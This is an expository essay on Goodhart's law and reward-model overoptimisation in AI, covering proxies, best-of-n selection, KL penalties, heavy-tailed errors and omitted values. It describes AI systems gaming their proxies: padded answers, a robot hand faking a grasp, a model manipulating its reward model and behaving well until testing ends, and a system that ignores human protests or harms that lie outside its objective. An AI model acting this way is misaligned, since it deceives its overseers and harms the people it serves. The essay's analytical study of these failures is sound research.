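# Goodhart's law and the danger of pursuing one value at any price in highly capable AI

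## Proxies, optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to what people want once they use it as a target. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. Line counts are a fair rough guide to how much a programmer has done when pay doesn't depend on them. When it does, a programmer earns more by writing ten lines where two would do, so the count becomes a worse guide to useful work.

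The *goal* is what people actually want from a system, whether or not anyone can state or measure it. For IBM, it was working software. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in for the goal, which for IBM was the line count. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a person or process selects outcomes for a high proxy score. A manager who glances at line counts once a year applies little pressure, and a payroll formula based on them applies much more. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expresses this in symbols. Each possible state of the world s has a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). The person or process choosing between states doesn't know enough to act on G, so it accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, and a higher c means more optimisation pressure.

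In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity that a central bank finds in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Goodhart was probably not the first to describe the problem. The psychologist Donald Campbell had been writing since 1969 that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. Jerome Ravetz's 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* described how skilled people game complex tasks to serve their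 own ends, though he did not state this as a law.

### How a language model gets its proxy

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then want it to give responses that people find good, but paying people to judge every response would cost too much. They instead show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each response a single score, which is a proxy for how good people would find it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two common ways of optimising for this score. In reinforcement learning, the developers adjust the language model in many small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-n selection, they leave the model unchanged, draw n responses from it, and keep the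 one with the highest score.

This arrangement can fail because the reward model mispredicts what the human judges would choose, or because the judges choose something other than what they want. Gao and colleagues give an example of the second failure, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

Researchers measure how far optimisation has moved a model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the starting model and q for the optimised one, this is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over responses y drawn from q, where q(y)/p(y) is how many times more likely the response has become. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Developers often use it in training too. They set the model's reward to its reward-model score minus a constant, β, times its KL divergence from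 the starting model, so the model is penalised for drifting away.

For best-of-n selection a simple formula gives the divergence:

log n − (n−1)/n

The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting model follows from how responses rank. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that score no higher. Ordinary responses have ranks spread evenly over that range, while the best of n has a rank with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which makes values near 1 much more likely. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winning responses. Since log u averages −1/n among the winners, the divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n. The best of 2 is then about 0.2 nats from the starting model, the best of 10 about 1.4, and the best of 100 about 3.6. When Gao and colleagues went from 1,000 samples to 60,000, the divergence rose from about 6 nats to about 10.

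*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. The formula, however, grows without limit as n increases. It is nearly exact when no single response is likely to appear twice among the n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts but not for yes-or-no answers.

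Within one method, KL divergence rises with optimisation pressure, but it is not a reliable way to compare pressure between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. A model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score, and even a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

### Four ways the link breaks

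Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The distinction is useful mainly because the mechanisms need different remedies. In particular, more data helps with some of them but not others.

**Regressional.** Anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the two. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the case of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. Height does go with ability, but the tallest candidates will on average play less well than their height suggests, since some of them are tall and clumsy. In AI, the noise sits in the reward model, whose score is the true quality of a response plus some error. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. A response that scores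 some distance above average can then expect only a fraction of that distance in real quality, and the fraction is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of any apparent gain is real.

More data reduces this problem but does not remove it. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that above this number, more comparisons gave better results after optimisation. Some error always remains, however, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". It is also the mildest of the four effects. If the errors follow a bell curve and no other mechanism is at work, real quality still rises whenever the score rises, only more slowly.

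**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when very high proxy scores arise only in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Height helps in basketball over the range that coaches normally see. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an AI example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models give very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

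Whether more data helps here depends on where it comes from. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, someone has modelled a relationship too crudely, for example by fitting a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. More observations from the ordinary range may reveal the curve but not the gauge's limit. Data from the extreme region would help, but collecting it requires going there first. Developers do a version of this when they periodically collect fresh human judgements on the partly optimised model's outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate, on assumptions they say need further testing, that this should raise the final result by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.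 They also calculate that it should leave the regressional part unchanged.

In the **causal** case, a proxy may be correlated with the goal without causing it, so changing the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the average mark without improving what anyone has learned. Answer length in language models is again an example, but for a different reason. If informative answers tend to be long, and judges prefer them because they are informative, then length predicts preference. The reward model learns to reward length, and optimisation produces padded answers that contain no more information. Unlike the extremal case, this can happen at ordinary lengths.

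More observations of the same kind don't help here, because the correlation in them is real. It would help to run an experiment that pads some answers, leaves others alone, and tests which ones the judges prefer. Even full knowledge of the present system may not be enough if the intervention changes it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who has an accurate map of wind speeds but builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.

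In the **adversarial** form, another agent with its own aims learns what the proxy is and acts on that knowledge. The standard example comes from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", so it is better treated as an illustration than as history.

They also give a small model in which the agent never changes the measure. The regulator's proxy is the regulator's goal plus some irrelevant factor X. The agent sees this and selects for its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, this product has no correlation with the agent's goal across all possible states, so the agent's choice looks harmless. But when the regulator selects for a high proxy score, it also unintentionally selects for high X. Among the states that remain, a high product does go with a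 high value of the agent's goal, so the regulator's selection makes the agent's choice serve that goal.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent exploits the measure, and in AI that agent may be the system under training. Gao and colleagues use the term only for a language model that actively manipulates its reward model. They judged the models they used in 2022 too weak to do so, but added that their results might stop holding once models became capable enough. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same worry about search: a large enough space of possible programs is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies, and a powerful search may find them. More data does not solve the problem, because an agent that adapted to the old measure can adapt to the corrected one. An agent that means to exploit the measure also has reason to behave well until testing is over, so the test data would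 look fine.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four types of Goodhart failure appear roughly in sequence as optimisation gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer no measurements to support this conjecture. If it is right, a proxy that has held up under weak optimisation has been tested only against the earlier types.

The mechanisms are also hard to tell apart in practice. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for human judges, and the score it gave rose at first and later fell. Regressional error that follows a bell curve cannot produce a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that errors with a different distribution could also explain it, and that causal failures would have looked much like regressional ones in their data.

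### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the regressional problem as the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen. With three options of equal true value, and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the excess is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig reproduced in the LessWrong essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

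The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a mistake in their simulation. The corrected figures for three options follow, with the gap between true values measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
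|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the decision-maker usually chooses correctly but still expects too much. Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and does not imply a bad choice. It has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. The econometrics paper *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections for the same bias when someone has tested several treatments and picked the one that looks best, and finds that the best correction depends on how much the treatments differ.

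Gelman's reassurance holds when all the estimates are about equally reliable. When they are not, choosing the highest estimate can favour the options that the decision-maker understands least. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who takes the highest estimate will pick a losing action about nine times in ten, because only a very uncertain estimate can come out at $80 or $100.

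Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the decision-maker writes down how good such options usually are and how noisy the estimates are likely to be. Each estimate is then moved towards the usual value, with noisier estimates moved further. This corrects the expected value of the chosen option and sometimes also changes the choice, as in an example from Demski and Garrabrant. In their example, true values lie close to zero, and every measurement is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An option that measures 9 is then almost certainly worth −1, and one that measures −8 is almost certainly worth 2. The Bayesian method therefore chooses the second option, although the first has the higher measurement.

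The remedy depends on the quality of its assumptions. Readers of the LessWrong essay objected that the corrected figures are still estimates, and that nobody had said where the prior beliefs should come from. Demski and Garrabrant add that the calculation is often too hard to carry out. They also doubt that anyone's prior beliefs would account for the faults of a proposal that a search has optimised to look good according to those beliefs. These problems are minor in a choice among three investments, but they matter much more in a search through billions of possibilities, because a flaw anywhere in the assumptions creates options that look better than they are.

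Arbital uses the term Goodhart's curse, coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. People try to convey their goal to an AI system and end up giving it a proxy, which may be right on average. But searching for the highest proxy score also selects for cases where the proxy most overstates the goal, because the overstatement raises their scores. This can happen without any ill will or intent to find loopholes, just as the highest bidder in an auction can overpay without meaning to.

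Designers could have the system treat its proxy as an estimate of what people want, and improve the estimate as it learns. Arbital agrees that they should try this, but argues that someone must still define what the system is estimating, and that definition can be wrong. Suppose it says that human values are whatever human brains want most, in some technical sense, and this turns out to be heroin. An early system knows little about brains, so it stays cautious and treats people's protests as evidence. A later system that has studied brains thoroughly has settled the question as defined, so it no longer treats the protests as informative and loses the caution that came from its ignorance.

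How general Goodhart's curse is remains disputed, and according to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for it. Garrabrant gave a counterexample: if proxy and goal follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation, picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high goal value, and will probably get a very high one. Achieving the goal can also raise the proxy even when maximising the proxy would not achieve the goal. A system that made people truly happy would produce more smiles than there are now, but one that maximised smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces and make nobody happy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that one relevant condition is how common very large errors are.

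According to Arbital, the curse should worsen as systems become more capable, because a stronger search covers more possibilities and can exploit smaller mistakes in the definition of the score. IBM's programmers could pad their code only so far, because they got tired, most of them presumably cared about the software too, and colleagues had to read what they wrote. An AI system might have none of these limits if it pursued one value at any price, meaning that no loss of other values would be large enough to make it stop.

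## When optimising a proxy harder starts to do harm

The proxy score of any candidate, whether it is a plan, a job applicant or a language model's response, equals its goal value plus an error:

M = G + ξ

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the difference between the proxy M and the goal G, whatever its cause. The equation is true by definition, so predicting anything from it requires assumptions about how large ξ can get, how often it gets that large, and whether it depends on G. With those assumptions, one can work out the expected goal value of a candidate selected for a high M, and whether stricter selection keeps raising it.

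### A mild case and a harmful case

In the mild case, the goal G and the error ξ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates has an average proxy score of about √2 × 3.24 = 4.58. Goal and error have the same spread, so on average half of this score, about 2.29, comes from the goal. Adding candidates always raises the expected goal value, although each tenfold increase raises it by less than the one before.

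In the harmful case, the goal again follows a standard normal distribution, but on average one candidate in 1,000 has an error of +100 and the rest have no error. The faulty candidates' goal values average 0, like the other candidates'.

| Number of candidates | Expected goal of the winner, mild case | Chance of at least one faulty candidate | Expected goal of the winner, harmful case |
|---|---|---|---|
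| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 100% | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | almost 100% | 3.24 |

With 10 candidates, there is usually no faulty one, and the candidate with the highest proxy score really is the best. With 1,000, at least one is usually faulty, and a faulty candidate is then chosen because no ordinary candidate scores close to 100. The 37% of cases with no faulty candidate contribute 0.37 × 3.24, or about 1.19, to the expected goal. The remaining 0.18 comes from cases with several faulty candidates, where the best of them is chosen. The expected goal peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 candidates and falls to its lowest point, about 0.88, near 2,500.

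The expected goal then recovers, because every fault adds the same 100 points. About 1,000 of a million candidates are faulty, and the proxy ranks those 1,000 by goal. A true heavy tail prevents this recovery. The errors then have no maximum, so a wider search keeps finding larger ones. If the errors are independent of a goal that has a limited range, the expected goal falls back to the average of an unselected candidate and stays there.

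The harmful proxy would do better than the mild one in ordinary testing. It picks the better of two random candidates about 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the mild proxy. This test measures average accuracy, which depends on typical candidates, so it can miss failures among the few top-scoring candidates that strong selection would choose.

### Why the tail of the error matters

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. The tail of the error distribution affects how strongly a high proxy score indicates a high goal value. For example, two candidates may both have a proxy score of 10, one with a goal value of 1 and an error of 9, the other with a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. If the errors are standard normal, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is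 strong evidence for the better candidate. The ratio falls to 2.7 if the errors are exponential with mean 1, and to 1.5 if their density follows a power law, x⁻⁴.

At a proxy score of 100, the ratio is enormous for normal errors, still 2.7 for exponential errors, and down to 1.04 for power-law errors. In the power-law case, a very high score therefore gives almost no information about the goal.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a theorem about best-of-n selection. The theorem assumes that the goal has a limited range and that the error is independent of it. With normally distributed errors, the expected goal rises towards its maximum as n grows. With errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average, so if any amount of selection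 helped, there is a best n beyond which more selection does harm.

The harm can take a long time to appear. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the expected value of the goal began to fall before n reached 512, however strongly the proxy and goal were correlated. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

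### Weak, strong and benign outcomes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure optimisation pressure by the fraction of candidates that survive selection. They ask whether the proxy M and the goal G stay correlated among the survivors as that fraction shrinks. In their terms, Goodhart's law is weak if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful. The following results assume that the goal and the error are independent and that the power laws have finite variance.

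| Goal | Error | Result as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation goes to zero very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero and the expected goal stays at a plateau |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative and the expected goal rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal | Correlation goes to one |
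| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the goal | Correlation turns negative |

The plateau can be high. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, it is 0.90 out of a possible 1 when the error is exponentially distributed and averages a tenth of the goal's range.

The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. When a power-law error exceeds a threshold, the likely size of the excess grows in proportion to the threshold. A candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass selection, so if it passes, its score tends to exceed the cutoff by more. The highest scores among the selected candidates therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

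The point at which harder optimisation starts to do harm varies greatly. For a uniform goal and small power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that it comes when the fraction of options kept is roughly the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's. Even a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal corresponds to a ratio of 0.14, so taking fewer than the top 14% could already be counterproductive. In an example where the goal also followed a power law and the ratio was 1/256, the correlation turned negative only among roughly the top one in four million.

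They also tried log-normal errors, for which they had no theorem. In their numerical calculations, the expected goal rose, fell and then rose again to a better level, but they warned that these calculations might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, so Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that any second rise would be temporary.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the proxy's error depends on the goal. It averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. Selecting more strictly on the proxy then drives the goal's expected value down without limit. Someone who checked only the error's average and variance at each goal value would find nothing wrong.

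Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption more generally. They also define the outcomes differently, by what happens to the goal itself:

| Outcome | Expected goal under ever stricter selection | Correlation among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Goes to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Goes to its maximum | Goes to zero |
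| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Goes to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The mild example above is benign because the expected goal keeps growing, even though M and G become almost uncorrelated among the survivors. Majka and El-Mhamdi define "strong" more strictly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang did in the earlier paper. A uniform goal with independent power-law errors is strong by the earlier definition but only weak by the later one, because the goal falls to its average but no lower. By either definition, it would have been better to stop optimising earlier.

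Majka and El-Mhamdi prove results for two kinds of dependence. In one, goal and error jointly follow a bell curve and the goal has the larger variance. The expected goal of candidates scoring above m then approaches

m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M)

where Cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. The outcome is benign whatever the dependence between goal and error. The formula also shows that the condition on the variances is stricter than necessary, because the expected goal grows whenever M and G are positively correlated overall. This agrees with Garrabrant's counterexample to Goodhart's curse. But a joint bell curve is a special case, in which the relationship between proxy and goal is the same at the extremes as in the middle.

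Another result concerns an exponentially distributed goal and power-law errors that tend to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for large errors then also selects for small goals, so the expected goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value, as the selection threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the usual effect of tail weight. If the error's density falls as x⁻³, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by four, and if it falls as x⁻⁵, by sixteen. This reversal depends on the particular way the goal and error are linked, and the result doesn't show how often dependence between them causes it.

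### Harm without heavy tails

When a proxy's error depends on the goal value, even normally distributed errors can do harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which goal values follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for candidates with goal values below −1 or above 1, and has a normally distributed error with mean zero for those in between. A score of 10 almost certainly comes from a mediocre candidate with a large error, because candidates with a goal value of 10 are much rarer. The paper says that the expected goal value approaches 0 as the score rises. The correct limit is 1, because even among mediocre candidates, a higher goal value makes a high score easier to reach. The paper's point still holds, since the expected goal value would grow without limit if the errors were normal and independent of the goal.

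Gui and colleagues prove a general version. When the proxy's error is normally distributed but its spread depends on the goal value, picking the candidate with the highest proxy score from a larger and larger pool moves the expected goal value towards the value where the spread is greatest. If errors vary most for bad candidates, the chosen candidate eventually becomes worse on average than a random pick. In their simulations, this happened even in a case where the proxy ranked as many as 83% of pairs correctly.

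For questions with right and wrong answers, the turning point has a simple approximate formula. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the proxy scores of correct and of wrong answers as two bell curves. Correct answers have the higher mean, but wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

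n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the predicted turning point is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore shift the predicted turning point by a factor of several hundred.

Optimising a proxy harder can do harm even when the proxy's errors are limited. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model with five outputs and two proxies, neither of which overstates quality by more than 0.9. One proxy overrates low-quality outputs that are rare at first. As optimisation for this proxy gets stronger, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The other proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, so a harmful option is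 close to the starting point.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep a language model within the range where its reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely when the proxy score has a heavy tail. A model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

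It does so by occasionally producing responses with extremely high scores. Suppose a model produces responses that score above t with total probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. If such responses were already very rare, this change adds at least about 10 to the model's average score. The table gives the resulting KL divergence from the starting model, in nats, for three kinds of tail in the starting model's scores.

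| Threshold t | Power law, where the chance of exceeding x is x⁻³ | Exponential with mean 1 | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Under the power law, all three KL divergences are below the 3.6 nats of best-of-100 selection, and the divergence approaches zero as the rare responses become more extreme. KL divergence averages the logarithm of each response's change in probability, weighted by its new probability. A response that goes from one in a billion to one in a hundred therefore contributes a large logarithm multiplied by only a hundredth.

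This theorem does not assume independence. To apply it to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that a response is generated token by token without outside randomness, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold for the usual training on single responses, but less obviously for an agent acting in a changing environment. If the goal is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the starting model can achieve hardly any more of the goal than the starting model does. The result is a very high proxy score with almost no improvement in the goal, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

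Reassuringly, they also prove that if goal and error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the best model under a KL penalty achieves an arbitrarily high goal value as the penalty is relaxed. Again assuming independence, they prove a similar division between heavy- and light-tailed errors for a different method of optimisation, which picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold.

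The negative theorem shows that such bad models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, KL divergence and proxy score would more likely both grow, which could allow performance on the true goal to improve too. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL divergence, because once the proxy score is very high, a model can gain more within the cap by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving ordinary responses. A reward with an upper limit would rule out the catastrophe, but it can introduce a different fault. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

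Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which raises the ratio between new and old probabilities to a power before averaging. This penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily. They prove that capping Rényi divergence limits how much the proxy score can rise, but this guarantees nothing about the goal. The proof covers tails up to a class called sub-Weibull, which can be heavier than exponential but does not include power laws.

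They tested the idea on a small language model, creating heavy tails artificially by raising its reward scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. The score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the goal, rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and then mostly levelled off with Rényi penalties. Changing the scores this way kept the responses in the same order, so best-of-n selection would have picked the same ones. Reinforcement learning also responds to how far apart the scores are, so the change gave extreme scores more influence.

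### Error tails in real reward models

Measuring a reward model's errors requires knowing the true goal, so Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores of two open reward models instead, arguing that light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

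They also searched directly for strings that Starling would score very highly. If the chat model produced the best string they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average score by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart requires enormous score gains from a small increase in KL divergence, and this result is far from that. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it cannot rule out strings that would produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for.

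These findings are puzzling because Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation in similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and goal are not independent, so responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They also say that better searches might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI might have had them.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt had 32 responses. The top eighth of responses by score were correct more often than average in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and the six exceptions were all in coding. One reward model did best when choosing between two programs, and had lost about 6 percentage points of correctness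 by 32. Three others did worse than random selection even with two programs, and had lost between 8 and 17 points by 32.

One of those three was a Starling 7B model, a kind whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Across Gui and colleagues' data, the shape of the scores alone also predicted failure poorly. The failures occurred because incorrect programs were overrepresented among the top scores, which supports the explanation based on dependence. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as Gui and colleagues' measure of the top scores did. A proxy can be right 99.9% of the time and still fail, as in the toy example, but the reward models that failed in these tests were mostly ones that ranked poorly in general.

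The evidence covers modest amounts of selection on tasks with checkable answers. Tail shape may also differ between prompts, so a reward model that looks safe on average could still be unsafe on particular requests. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes such differences in its method for choosing among responses.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand how much optimisation is too much. They identify two sources of error. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data is finite and training stops before it reaches the optimum. The objective also fails to capture what developers want, because nobody can write human preferences fully as a mathematical function. Citing El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and Majka and El-Mhamdi, they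 say the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error. They conclude that, because nobody can express the goal mathematically, nobody can know the tail of the error or find the point at which optimisation turns harmful. They consider a strong Goodhart outcome a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimisation.

Whether optimising a proxy harder does harm depends on what the proxy's error is like. It is hard to dispute that some error always remains, but that alone implies little about harm. In the mild example, the error varies as much as the goal does, and optimisation still never backfires.

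The argument is weaker when it moves from "nobody can express the goal" to "nobody can know the error". People can often recognise a good result that they could not define, so they can learn about the error by judging a sample of results. Gui and colleagues did this with automatic checks. They used half of their data to choose a maximum n for each reward model and task, and the other half to test it. In the six failing combinations, this cap improved correctness by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. At least for those tasks, they could find the point where harder optimisation starts to do harm before relying on the cap.

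They could not look beyond the range they had tested, and on this point Maier and colleagues have a stronger case. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault affecting only the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ, and that no finite set of responses can guarantee continued improvement once n exceeds the size of the set. In the harmful example, someone who tests 100 candidates has a 90% chance of seeing no fault. Checking is also much harder for a goal such as good career advice than for a program that passes its tests, though passing tests is itself only a proxy for good code.

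Maier and colleagues claim that strong Goodhart is the default, but they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. They write that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which the theorems don't support as a general rule. An exponential error has a heavier tail than a goal between 0 and 1, yet the expected goal only levels off. A light-tailed error can also do harm if it is most variable for bad outcomes. They support their claim by arguing that the proxy leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. But many small independent errors add up to something close to a bell curve, which has a light tail. A heavy tail would need at least one source of very large errors, or errors that reinforce each other.

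Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimisation by stopping training early or restricting model size. If the breaking point is unknown, there is reason for caution, but nobody can calculate how early to stop or how small a model must be. Tests can support a limit within the range where someone has checked the goal directly. Even that limit applies only to the model and kind of task tested, since a new model produces different candidates, which may exploit errors in the proxy that the old model's candidates never reached.

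## What happens to the values an objective leaves out

A proxy can perfectly measure some of the things people want and still lead to very bad results because it leaves out others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a haulage firm that planned its routes only for early arrival would run its engines at full power and give its drivers no sleep, because rest takes up hours the lorries could spend on the road.

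Russell wrote "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that his claim is not obviously true in every case. It probably holds when the system has to maximise some variable, but it may not when the system only has to bring its variables to ordinary values, such as a factory's usual output of widgets. Even then, asking for that output as reliably as possible (the "variance minimisation" of the title) can bring the problem back, because the system can nearly always use more resources to make sure.

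The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people gave it would also understand the problems it was causing them. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that the program may well understand these problems but would have no reason to stop, because they concern things people left out of its goals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and claims that a model cannot distinguish its proxy from the task behind it. Russell's reply doesn't depend on this claim, since a system could accurately describe what people would have preferred and still have no reason to act on it.

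### Four goods and one budget

Suppose four goods share a budget of 100 units. True value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four quantities, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy is the same sum over only two of them. At the start there are 10 units of each good, and 60 units of the budget are unspent.

| Stage | Each counted good | Each omitted good | Proxy | True value |
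|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Budget fully spent | 40 | 10 | 7.38 | 11.98 |
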